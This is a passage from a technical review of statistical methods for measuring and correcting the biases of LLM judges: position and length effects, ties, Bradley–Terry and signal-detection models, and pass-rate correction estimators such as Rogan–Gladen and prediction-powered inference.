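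The collapse at level 4 is the least surprising result, because the prompt defines these pairs as ties, so even a judge that detected the missing step should have declared one. Zhao and colleagues treat this level as a stress test, not a recommendation. Level 3 is more informative because its prompt explicitly allows the judge to use the missing step as a tiebreaker, yet Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma still declared ties on 21% to 57% of comparisons.

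On this evidence, the mild warning at level 1 offered the best tradeoff. It stopped the judges from choosing vaguer answers with citations, and it lowered performance on the pairs with a missing step by at most 3 points. Testing the prompts only on plain errors would not have revealed the harm from the stricter ones, because the three commercial judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time.

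### Three meanings of a tie

Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties by the kind of pair. If two answers have the same content and differ only in citation display, a tie is correct. If people also can't settle on a winner, a tie may reflect calibrated doubt. On the 100 pairs with the slightly vaguer answer, at least one annotator called a tie 96% of the time, and at level 3 the commercial judges did so 98.5% to 99% of the time. If people agree that one answer is better, a tie means the evaluation has missed a real difference.

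The ties at level 3 on the pairs with a missing step were mostly of that last kind. People called 9% of those pairs ties. They also called ties on 12% of the pairs that Claude called ties, and on 15% of the pairs that DeepSeek did. The judges' ties were therefore only slightly more likely than chance to fall on the pairs that people found hard to separate.

The two-step method in the table, TRACE, hides source titles and citation markers from the judge instead of asking the judge to ignore them. In one call, the model rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields, including the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them and any missing support. In a second call, the model compares the records without seeing the original answers. This recovered 96.5% to 100% of the better-answer choices. TRACE also removed citation bias when GPT-5.5 directly compared complete answers with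 and without citations. GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 371 of 400 comparisons under the ordinary prompt and in none with TRACE.

The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. Its success is also less impressive than it looks. Zhao and colleagues made the worse answers by removing a step, and the record has a field for missing support, so the first call may do much of the judging before the comparison starts. An earlier version that kept only what mattered for correctness could still lose differences in quality.

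### Raising the bar for a winner

Usami and colleagues made judges stricter in a more general way. In the neutral prompt, they asked the judge which answer was better. In the strict prompt, they told it to name a winner only if that answer's advantage was material enough to justify choosing it for later use, and to call a tie if the evidence was insufficient.

The first test gave Qwen2.5-32B a strict prompt and used the 60 pairs of equally good answers, plus another set in which one answer met one more checklist requirement than the other. With this prompt, the share of calls that named a winner between equally good answers fell from 25.8% to zero. But the judge's detection rate for the one-requirement gap also fell, from 94% to 50%, and it called a tie when it missed the gap.

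A shift in the criterion could explain all of this. Suppose the judge declares a tie when the difference in evidence falls inside a zone centred on zero. The neutral results imply that the zone extends 1.13 standard deviations either side and that one extra requirement shifts the difference by 2.69. If the strict prompt widened the zone to 2.69 either side, the judge would detect half of the one-requirement gaps and name a winner between equally good answers in only 0.7% of calls, so a small test could easily record none. The same data would also fit a modest loss of discriminability, or even a gain. Because the judge made no false preferences under the strict prompt, the data can't put an upper limit on its discriminability.

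A later study used 102 new tasks from RewardBench 2, each with a preferred and a rejected answer shown in both orders. The table gives correct, tied and wrong verdicts out of 204, first under the neutral prompt and then under the strict one. Usami and colleagues ran the last two judges in the table later, on the same tasks.

| Judge | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 168 → 120 | 1 → 67 | 35 → 16 |
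| Qwen3.6-35B | 178 → 162 | 3 → 14 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | 185 → 183 | 1 → 2 | 18 → 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 182 → 177 | 12 → 15 | 10 → 12 |

Usami and colleagues required the lower confidence limit for the share of correct verdicts to reach 0.75. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B passed with the neutral prompt but failed with the strict one, with lower limits of 0.539 and 0.745. The two later judges passed with both prompts. In a test on exact copies, none of the eight combinations would have looked worse under the strict prompt, because there is no real difference for the judge to miss.

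The counts allow a rough separation of criterion and discriminability. With the same centred zone of ties,

d′ = [z(correct) − z(wrong)]/√2

where the two proportions are shares of all verdicts, including ties. For Qwen2.5-32B, d′ goes from 1.33 to 1.16, and for Qwen3.6-35B from 1.66 to 1.35. The judge that lost 48 correct verdicts therefore appears to have lost less discriminability than the one that lost 16. Qwen3.6-35B also made more wrong choices with the strict prompt. A wider zone of ties can't cause that, since it can only turn choices into ties, but five extra errors are too few to rule out chance.

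Neither estimate is precise, and the zone was clearly not centred for Qwen2.5-32B. The model's share of correct verdicts fell from 87% to 46% in one presentation order, but only from 78% to 72% in the other. The strict prompt may have moved the two edges of the zone by different amounts. Usami and colleagues couldn't rule out effects from the order of the calls or changes in how the model was served.

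A strict prompt can also do more harm on some tasks than on others. In a third study, on 485 other RewardBench 2 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B's agreement with the benchmark's labels fell from 86% to 80% under the strict prompt. On tasks that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, agreement fell from 59% to 38%.

### What would show that discriminability stayed the same?

Each prompt in these tests produced only one operating point, either a pair of hit and false-alarm rates or a split between correct, tied and wrong verdicts. Converting that point to d′ requires assuming a shape for the evidence distributions, and the example with a slope of 0.6 shows how far a wrong assumption can mislead. Adding a second prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a line through the two points gives the slope only if discriminability stayed the same, and whether it did is the question the tests were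 meant to answer.

If a judge gives scores from 1 to 5, or exposes its log-odds as in Laubrock's study, an analyst can draw a whole ROC curve for each of the neutral and strict prompts. The curves should coincide if only the criterion moved. But if the strict prompt pushed nearly every score to the same value, there would be too little of its curve to compare.

Another design varies the strength of the evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* describes questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room, for which a fixed rule calculates how much the tool would help or harm. The model's rate of saying "yes" is then fitted by

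P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp[−a(u − τ)])

where u is the calculated benefit, the slope a is the model's sensitivity and τ is the benefit at which it says "yes" half the time. Shifting the models' internal activations in a chosen direction moved τ, and training four models to imitate their shifted versions made the move permanent without a significant change in a. For judges, the benefit would be the gap in quality between two answers. Usami and colleagues had pairs with gaps of one to five requirements, but they tested the strict prompt only at zero, one and five, which is too few to fit a slope.

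The models in the tool study also responded mainly to whether a tool helped, not to how much it helped. In nine of the 21 models with a well-estimated criterion, the "yes" rate never reached one half, so τ had to be extrapolated. A curve fitted to quality gaps could have the same weakness.

An analyst can also hold the false-alarm rate fixed and compare hit rates. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compares seven judges, setting each one's threshold so that its verdict stays the same for at least 90% of edits that shouldn't matter. At those thresholds, the judges responded to an average of 31.9% of the edits that did matter, and the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1%. The same matching would work for two prompts given to one judge, provided the judge reports scores that the analyst can threshold.

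In any design, failing to find a significant change in discriminability doesn't show that it is unchanged. As Usami and colleagues point out, that claim needs an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides beforehand how large a change would matter and then tests whether the true change is smaller. For a judge like A, ruling out a change of 0.3 in d′ would require about 270 good and 270 bad answers under each prompt, even if the measured change were exactly zero and the verdicts were independent.

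## Which estimators work for pairwise verdicts?

An analyst can estimate a judge's position bias from its verdicts alone if the order of the answers varies enough. No estimator can separate a preference for long answers from the effect of answer quality without extra information, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

### The Bradley–Terry model with a position term

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a score, θ. The competitor may be a single answer or a model that wrote many answers. The difference between two scores predicts the verdict:

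log-odds of preferring a to b = θ(a) − θ(b)

When a's score is 1 point higher than the other item's, a wins 73% of the time, and when it is 2 points higher, a wins 88% of the time. Only the gap between scores affects these probabilities, so the analyst can set the average score to zero.

Now suppose a comes first. Let κ be the judge's preference for the first position, x a feature such as length, and w the judge's preference for that feature. Then

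log-odds of picking a = θ(a) − θ(b) + κ + w[x(a) − x(b)]

The position term usually matters far more than the features. Liu and colleagues fitted models of this kind to 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. Adding a position term for each judge cut prediction error on new verdicts (log loss) by 14% to 23%. Adding only length, or only a term for answers from the judge's own model family, cut it by 1% or less. On MT-Bench, the position term also moved GPT-4 above Claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes. This was the only change in the ranking of six models, so the better predictions are stronger evidence for the position term.

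Leaving out κ distorts the estimates most when the orders are unbalanced. In one calculation, a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1, and the better answer comes first in 40% of pairs. The model without κ estimates the judge's sensitivity at 0.53, while the model with κ recovers the true value.

### What comparisons can't identify

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons between fixed answers can't determine w. Take any number δ, add δ × x to every answer's score and subtract δ from w. The log-odds become

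[θ(a) + δx(a)] − [θ(b) + δx(b)] + κ + (w − δ)[x(a) − x(b)]

The terms in δ cancel, which leaves the original expression. Every verdict is therefore as probable as before, so both versions fit the data equally well.

For example, if a long answer (x = 1) beats a short one (x = 0) by 1.5 in log-odds after adjusting for position, the long answer may be better by 1.5, or the judge may give a length bonus of 1.5 to an answer that is no better. Comparing more answers doesn't separate these explanations, because the model fits equally well if the scores of all the long answers fall by the same amount that the bonus rises.

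The position term κ does not have this problem, because it keeps its sign when the answers swap places, and no adjustment to the scores can produce the same effect.

The researchers checked the result on 48 sets of verdicts from four judges by fixing w at different values, refitting everything else and measuring how much worse the model fitted. The fit never worsened, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this, so the test mainly shows that collecting more data does not help to estimate w.

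Software will often report a value for w anyway. A Bayesian model needs a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data, and here the division of apparent quality between θ and w depends entirely on the prior. The usual prior treats any part of apparent quality that rises with length as bias, which is right only if long answers are no better than short ones on average. In one simulation, the correction helped when the correlation between quality and length was below about 0.45 and did harm above that. In other set-ups, the turning point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

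When the assumption holds, the gains can be large. The researchers built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and gave some of them elaborate wording that added no content. Fifteen judges compared the answers, and the task was to recover the five entirely correct answers. The table shows the share of those answers recovered for the five judges that gained most.

| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
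|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Seven stronger judges recovered all five answers without any correction. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred plain wording, fell from 0.93 to 0.87 with the correction. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were individually statistically significant, because the other three judges had too few sets of answers to test.

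The prior's assumption holds in this benchmark by design. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length lowered the share of top summaries recovered, from 0.52 to 0.43.

A majority vote over both orders recovered 0.61 of the correct answers for the five judges in the table, the same as no correction, because swapping the order does not correct for elaborate wording. Subtracting the part of the fitted scores predicted by length did as well as the full model (0.85 for both).

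The fitted position term κ was about 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so each would pick the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. Both still recovered all five correct answers. A judge with a large position bias can rank answers well if it sees every pair in both orders and the best answers are clearly better than the rest.

### Supplying the missing information

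One remedy is to apply the correction only if it agrees with a few trusted comparisons, called anchors, at least as well as the uncorrected model does. With ten or more anchors, this rule never applied the correction where length was a real sign of quality. The test covered 6,000 decisions for each number of anchors, but they came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

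The rule often rejected corrections that would have helped. It accepted 34% of them with 10 anchors and 59% with 40. For the five biased judges, using the rule with 40 anchors raised the share of correct answers recovered from 0.61 to 0.76, whereas always correcting would have raised it to 0.85.

The other remedy is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and give both the same θ. When a judge compares the two versions, θ cancels. The judge's log-odds of picking the first version are κ + w when the elaborate version comes first and κ − w when it comes second, so the analyst can solve for κ and w. With 40 pieces of content written both ways, some values of w fit the data much better than others.

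This measures how the judge responds to one kind of elaboration, which must add nothing of value. When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate one every time, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler, so no single number describes how length affects its verdicts.

When we rank models instead of individual answers, the data do determine w. Each model has a single score but writes answers of many lengths, so the score can't absorb the effect of length. But if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, w will include some of the effect of quality.

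*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to MT-Bench. It estimates a preference of 0.17 in log-odds for the second position, 0.16 for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.41 for models from the judge's own family. The last figure is doubtful. The paper describes the verdicts as GPT-4's, and if GPT-4 was the only judge, the same models were in the judge's family throughout, so a bias towards OpenAI's models can't be separated from those models being better. Liu and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity can remain with several judges when all the judges and models come from two families. Adding a judge from a third family would resolve it.

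### Comparing the options

The table compares the main ways to analyse pairwise verdicts. The methods that estimate position bias all treat it as constant for each judge unless the analyst adds further terms.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, no position term | Quality mixed with position bias | One call per pair | Favours whichever answers came first more often |
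| Averaged orders | Which answer the judge prefers | Two calls per pair | Understates how well the judge discriminates |
| Probit or logistic regression with an intercept | Discriminability and position bias | Varied order and trusted labels, or quality scores fitted from many comparisons | Misleads if the bias varies between pairs |
| Hierarchical regression | The same, for many judges or tasks at once | Several judges or tasks | Pulls an unusual judge towards the average |
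| Order-effect model with ties | Quality, position bias and readiness to declare a tie | Varied order and a tie option | Misleads if ties don't reflect closeness |
| Full probability distribution | Strength of preference on each pair | The judge's probabilities, in both orders | Has little to work with if the judge is always near 0% or 100% |
| BayesJudge | Chance of a win, tie or loss on each pair, with each judge's bias | Both orders and annotators' labels that allow ties | Can move the result towards the AI judge's view |
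| DIAL | Human preference score for each model | Many AI verdicts and some human ones | Misleads if people's ranking departs from the AI judges' |

### Regression and small samples

The two-order formulas are a regression in disguise. Let s be +½ when the better answer comes first and −½ when it comes second. Then

z(P(first)) = −c + √2 × d′ × s

For the judge in the worked example, the fitted intercept is 0.76 and the slope is 1.77. These give c = −0.76 and d′ = 1.25, the same values the formulas give. The fitted model is a probit regression, and replacing z with log-odds makes it a logistic regression.

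A regression also gives margins of error and can include other variables. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains that analysts who compare groups by calculating d′ for each person and then averaging the results ignore how uncertain each value is. The problem is worst when people complete different numbers of trials. *Skewed Score* (2025) applies the same family of regressions to AI judges, including tests for length bias in pairwise verdicts.

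A hierarchical regression gives each judge its own intercept and slope but assumes that they come from a common distribution. It pulls the estimates for a judge with little data towards the average and barely changes those for a judge with plenty. This helps if a judge never picks the first answer when it is worse, because the formulas then give an infinite d′, while the hierarchical model gives a large but finite one. However, the model will underestimate an unusually strong bias if the judge has given only a few verdicts.

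Errors in verdicts on the same prompt also tend to be correlated. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time when they treated all verdicts as independent, but 94% to 95% of the time when they allowed for dependence within each prompt.

### Modelling ties

Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1970, and he and Robert Beaver added order effects in 1977. *BayesJudge* uses a similar formula. For a pair of answers A and B with A shown first, the three possible verdicts have the weights

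A wins: exp(θ + β)

tie: exp(τ)

B wins: exp(−θ − β)

and the probability of each verdict is its weight divided by the sum of the three. Here θ is the preference for A over B, τ is the readiness to declare a tie, and β is the preference for the first position. When B comes first, β changes sign.

Suppose θ and β are both 0.5 and τ is 0. With A first, the judge picks A 67% of the time, declares a tie 24% of the time and picks B 9% of the time. With B first, the three verdicts are equally likely. If the two calls are independent, the judge picks A in one order and declares a tie in the other 30% of the time. In the model, this mixed result counts as evidence of a slight preference for A, and a flip counts as two opposing verdicts, so no tie rule is needed.

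Modelling ties improves predictions slightly compared with counting each tie as half a win. In Liu and colleagues' fits that gave all judges the same sensitivity, it reduced the prediction error on all four datasets, by up to 2%. Keeping the half-win rule but letting sensitivity differ between judges reduced the error more on every dataset, by up to 3%.

The model assumes that judges declare ties when answers are close in quality, but some don't. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, seemed to declare ties only when texts were identical, so its ties would provide little information about how close different answers are in quality.

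*BayesJudge* proves that no model can recover ties from a judge that had to choose. A judge that picks A on 60% of calls may prefer A 60% of the time and B 40%. It could also prefer A 30% of the time, prefer B 20%, and be undecided on the other 50%, where it guesses A 60% of the time and B 40%.

### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge's probabilities contain more information than its choice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the judge's most probable verdict or score with the average weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

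They also tested whether to combine the two orders before or after taking a verdict. Llama 3.1 8B judged pairs from RewardBench and could answer first, second or tie. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%, with half credit for ties. Combining the probabilities first and then taking a verdict gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%.

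This gain can come only from pairs that received different verdicts in the two orders. If all of those pairs were flips, which score 50%, choosing a winner from the combined probabilities must have scored at least 66% on them, because an overall gain of 16.4 points requires an average gain at least that large on those pairs. So this judge could often discriminate on pairs that it flipped, and recording them as ties discarded real preferences.

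The averaging method affects the strength of the result. For the judge in the worked example, averaging the probabilities gives the better answer 75%, while averaging the log-odds gives it 83%, which is the logistic model's figure for the same judge without bias. Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and the judge has a position effect of 2. The averaged probabilities imply that A leads B by 0.45 and B leads C by 0.45, so A should lead C by 0.90, but the averaged probability for A and C implies a lead of 1.05.

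Asking a judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict can put nearly all the probability on one option, leaving little to average. On RewardBench, it cut the spread of GPT-4o's pairwise verdict probabilities from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the smaller judges, reasoning usually improved pairwise choices despite the lost information.

A judge's probabilities or scores may also need calibrating. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proposes using a small set of trusted labels to fit a curve that maps the judge's preference for model A over model B to the probability that A really wins. The analyst then averages the curve's predictions over all the unlabelled pairs to estimate A's win rate. The suggested logistic curve gives 50% when the judge shows no preference, so the analyst has to remove any position bias first.

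The evidence for this approach is still limited. In Sood's data, GPT-4.1-nano scored answers separately and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels. GPT-4.1-nano gave different scores to the two answers in 26 same-prompt pairs, and it agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of them. But 18 of the 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and it agreed on only four of the other eight.

### BayesJudge

BayesJudge, from the paper of that name, combines AI judges' verdicts with annotators' labels and updates its estimates with each new pair. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which shows how often that person reports a win for A, a tie or a win for B for each of these three underlying verdicts. It gives each AI judge a position bias, β, as in the formula for ties.

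The method keeps many possible sets of β values, each with a weight. For each new pair, it

1. finds the preference and tie readiness that best explain the labels under each set of β values;
2. raises the weight of the sets that explain the labels well and lowers the others;
3. averages the resulting chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B;
4. takes the likeliest of the three as the underlying verdict and updates the annotators' confusion matrices.

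The last step treats a probable verdict as certain, so an early mistake could reinforce itself.

The researchers first tested the method on 1,000 simulated pairs with two annotators and two AI judges. It estimated β as 0.01 for the judge built without bias and 1.40 for the one built to favour the first position. Forcing β to zero made predictions of new labels much worse, while leaving out the annotators' errors made little difference. The simulated verdicts came from the model that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

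On SummEval, the method combined labels from three experts and five crowdworkers with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in both orders. The researchers withheld each person's labels in turn and predicted them from the rest.

| Prediction from | Experts' labels | Crowdworkers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

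GPT-4o-mini agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers, so adding its verdicts moved the result towards the experts. That is an improvement only if the experts are right, which the method can't establish. An AI judge that agreed more with the crowdworkers would probably have moved the result the other way.

The method's uncertainty estimates were moderately useful. They tended to be higher for pairs on which people disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.40.

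### DIAL

DIAL, developed by Cai and colleagues, estimates how people would rank a set of models when human verdicts are scarce and AI verdicts are plentiful. It first fits a Bradley–Terry model with a position term to each AI judge's verdicts. It then estimates a ranking that the judges share, allowing for some judges following it more closely than others and for judges departing from it in similar ways.

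Finally, human comparisons adjust the shared ranking. In the simplest version, people's scores are the AI consensus multiplied by a single number fitted to the human data. The adaptive version also lets human comparisons change the consensus. It sets the weight on the AI verdicts by estimating how well each candidate weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

The benefit comes from estimating fewer parameters. With N models and n human comparisons, a ranking based on human data alone has an expected prediction error of about (N − 1)/(2n) above the minimum. If people's scores are a multiple of the AI consensus, and the consensus is known exactly, this excess error is 1/(2n), which for 20 models is one nineteenth as large.

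If people's preferences differ from the consensus, relying on it adds an error, Δ, that more human data can't remove. The simplest version beats human data alone only while n × Δ is below (N − 2)/2, where n is the number of human comparisons and N is the number of models. For 20 models that limit is 9, so with a Δ of 0.01, human data alone would do better after about 900 comparisons.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three human-preference benchmarks, Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. When they kept nearly all pairs in one order and swapped only 5%, a method that ignored order became much less accurate at predicting human verdicts. DIAL's accuracy was stable on all three, even after they added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

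DIAL also needed few human labels. On Chatbot Arena, it ranked the 20 models well even with small human samples. With samples that small, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the human data alone sometimes had no finite solution, and it needed 800 comparisons to have one in every trial. When AI verdicts were limited to 2,000, extra human labels barely improved the simplest version of DIAL but steadily improved the adaptive one.

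A rival method, AtC, performed about as well as adaptive DIAL once it had enough human data to run. But the version tested started from DIAL's AI consensus, with position effects already removed, so the result is better evidence about the final adjustment than about the handling of bias.

BayesJudge gives a verdict on each pair without assuming that a model's answers share a score, whereas DIAL scores only whole models.

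### When position bias is not constant

A single κ can miss a strong bias if the bias changes direction between pairs. Yin and colleagues found that judges favoured the first option when the options were good and the second when they were poor. Suppose a judge's position effect is +2 on half its pairs and −2 on the other half, with the same mix of quality gaps in each half. The fitted κ will be zero, so the judge will appear unbiased. For close pairs, the judge's estimated sensitivity will also be only about 42% of its true value, the same as in a model with no position term.

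When bias grows as answers get closer, an average correction may be too small for close comparisons, which are often the ones evaluators care about most. In Buchanan and Foster's study of investment choices, a constant fitted to Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on different portfolios would leave a position effect of at least 1.3 uncorrected on identical ones.

The bias also changes with the material, so using a κ measured on one benchmark to correct results on another could add bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position on summaries but had a κ of only 0.05 on the answers made from true and false statements.

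An analyst can check whether κ varies by fitting it separately for different tasks, quality levels and sizes of quality gap. If the estimates differ, the model should let κ depend on those variables. If the judge reports probabilities in both orders, the analyst can instead calculate the position effect on each pair from the two log-odds, without assuming it is constant.

### What judges reveal about one another

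The Dawid–Skene model (1979) is the standard method for estimating judges' error rates without trusted labels. Like the signal detection models for graded scores, it relies on agreement between judges and assumes that their errors are independent given the true verdict. The usual algorithm starts from an initial set of verdicts, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates as if those verdicts were correct. It then uses those rates to revise the verdicts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

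A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three judges choose between two verdicts and each is equally accurate on both. Let a be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that a guesser has an a of 0 and a perfect judge an a of 1. If errors are independent, the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree minus the rate at which they disagree is

A₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

The same holds for the other two pairs of judges, so

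a₁ = √(A₁₂ × A₁₃/A₂₃)

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, the A values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. That gives a₁ = 0.8, so judge 1's accuracy is 90%. Judges 2 and 3 have accuracies of 80% and 70%.

The full model gives each judge a separate error rate for each true verdict. If the verdicts are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", the analyst can calculate H and F from those rates, and then d′ and c. The analyst must still assume that most judges do better than chance, because the model would fit the data equally well if the true verdicts were reversed and most judges were usually wrong.

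Shared errors can make these estimates far too high. Suppose three judges are each 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, any two would agree on 68% of cases, but these judges often make the same mistakes, so any two agree on 90%. Every A is then 0.8, and the formula puts each judge's accuracy at 95%. Close pairs alone can cause shared errors, since they are hard for every judge.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested Dawid–Skene on tasks such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. It did worse than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%), better on another (89.5% against 88.7%) and about the same on two more. The nine judges' errors overlapped so much that the judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Using one judge from each model family didn't help, because judges from different families shared nearly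 as many errors as judges from the same family.

Models for pairwise verdicts have the same weakness. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate the ranking and each judge's discriminability together, without human labels. Judges with low estimates tended to contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the method averages each judge's verdicts over both presentation orders before fitting, so it also gives a low estimate to a judge that discriminates well but has a strong position bias. The low estimate may be a sensible weight for that judge's averaged verdicts, but it doesn't measure discriminability.

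If every judge has the same preference for long answers, the scores will include that preference. The substitution that hides one judge's length bias then hides the whole panel's, so adding judges who share the bias can't reveal it.

Newer methods such as CARE try to model the errors that judges share, but without labels they need assumptions about how those errors arise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when some trusted labels are available, using them to adjust all the judges' combined output usually works better than using them to select the few most accurate judges.

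## How should a biased judge's pass rates and alarm thresholds be corrected?

A small set of trusted labels is enough to correct a judge's pass rate, even if the judge is very lenient. The labels give estimates of the judge's hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, F. The analyst can then solve the earlier formula for the pass rate, p = g × H + (1 − g) × F, for the share of good answers:

g = (p − F)/(H − F)

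Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In medical terms H is the sensitivity of the test and 1 − F is its specificity, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator usually appears as

g = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Judge B from the first section passes 98% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. If 60% of a model's answers are good, B passes 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 78.8% of them. The formula converts this back to the true rate, (0.788 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) = 60%.

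B overstates the share of good answers unless that share is above 96%. It also shrinks the differences between models. If 40% of one model's answers are good and 80% of another's are, B passes 69% and 88%, so a 40-point gap appears as 19 points.

### Why a weak judge is hard to correct

The denominator, H − F, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. B has a J of 0.48, so a one-point error in its measured pass rate moves the estimate by 2.1 points. For the smallest model on VerifyBench, which accepted 88% of valid items and 78.6% of invalid ones, the same error moves the estimate by nearly 11 points.

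J depends on both the criterion and discriminability. Judge A has about the same d′ as B but a J of 0.68, and moving B's criterion to the midpoint would raise its J to about 0.70. The Rogan–Gladen formula removes the bias from B's leniency, but the estimate is still less precise than it would be with a better criterion.

The labels add errors of their own, because H and F are only estimates. With n verdicts from the judge and trusted labels for m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

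[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + g² × H(1 − H)/m₁]/(H − F)²

More verdicts shrink only the first term. An analyst could instead ignore the judge and estimate the share of good answers from the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates that, for a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers, the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats the same number of human labels only when that accuracy is above about 85%. That threshold assumes unlimited AI verdicts and an even mix of good and bad answers, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena did well enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini did well enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

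### Prediction-powered and efficient estimators

Other estimators, such as prediction-powered inference (PPI), use the same labels more efficiently. PPI calculates how much higher or lower the judge's pass rate is than people's on the labelled answers, and subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the rest. In the example, B's pass rate is 18.8 percentage points higher than people's on the labelled answers and 78.8% on the rest, so the estimate is 78.8 − 18.8 = 60%.

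A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm.

The efficient estimator uses the probability that an answer is good, given the judge's verdict. In the example, about 75% of the answers that B passes are good, as are about 6% of those it fails. The analyst estimates these two figures from the labels, counts each pass as 0.746 of a good answer and each fail as 0.057, and takes the average, which is again 60%. For scores from 1 to 5, the analyst instead finds the average human score for each score the judge gives.

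Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimator has the smallest large-sample variance in a broad class, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ matches that variance, and so does maximum likelihood, which estimates the share of good answers and the judge's two error rates together. Ordinary PPI is less precise than these three, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still.

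The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, calculated from their variance formulas for 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited AI verdicts, assuming 60% of answers are good. The weak judge has the error rates of the smallest VerifyBench model.

| Estimator | Judge A | Judge B | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.5 | ±9.7 | ±53 |
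| PPI | ±5.5 | ±5.8 | ±7.9 |
| Efficient estimator | ±5.0 | ±5.6 | ±6.7 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does worse than the human labels alone for all three judges. The efficient estimator does modestly better than the human labels alone. With it, unlimited verdicts from judge A help about as much as 165 extra human labels, compared with about 100 for judge B and about three for the weak judge.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the estimators on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes as the labelled set in each of 1,000 random splits. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. For some combinations of judge and model pair, intervals based on the raw AI verdicts never contained the true win rate.

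The 90% intervals from the efficient estimator, PPI++ and maximum likelihood were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary PPI's were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which gave almost no information. But a standard interval using only the 41 to 49 votes in each labelled set would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. In this test, the best estimators avoided the damage from a bad judge, but using its verdicts gave no visible improvement over the labelled votes alone.

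### When the labels come from different answers

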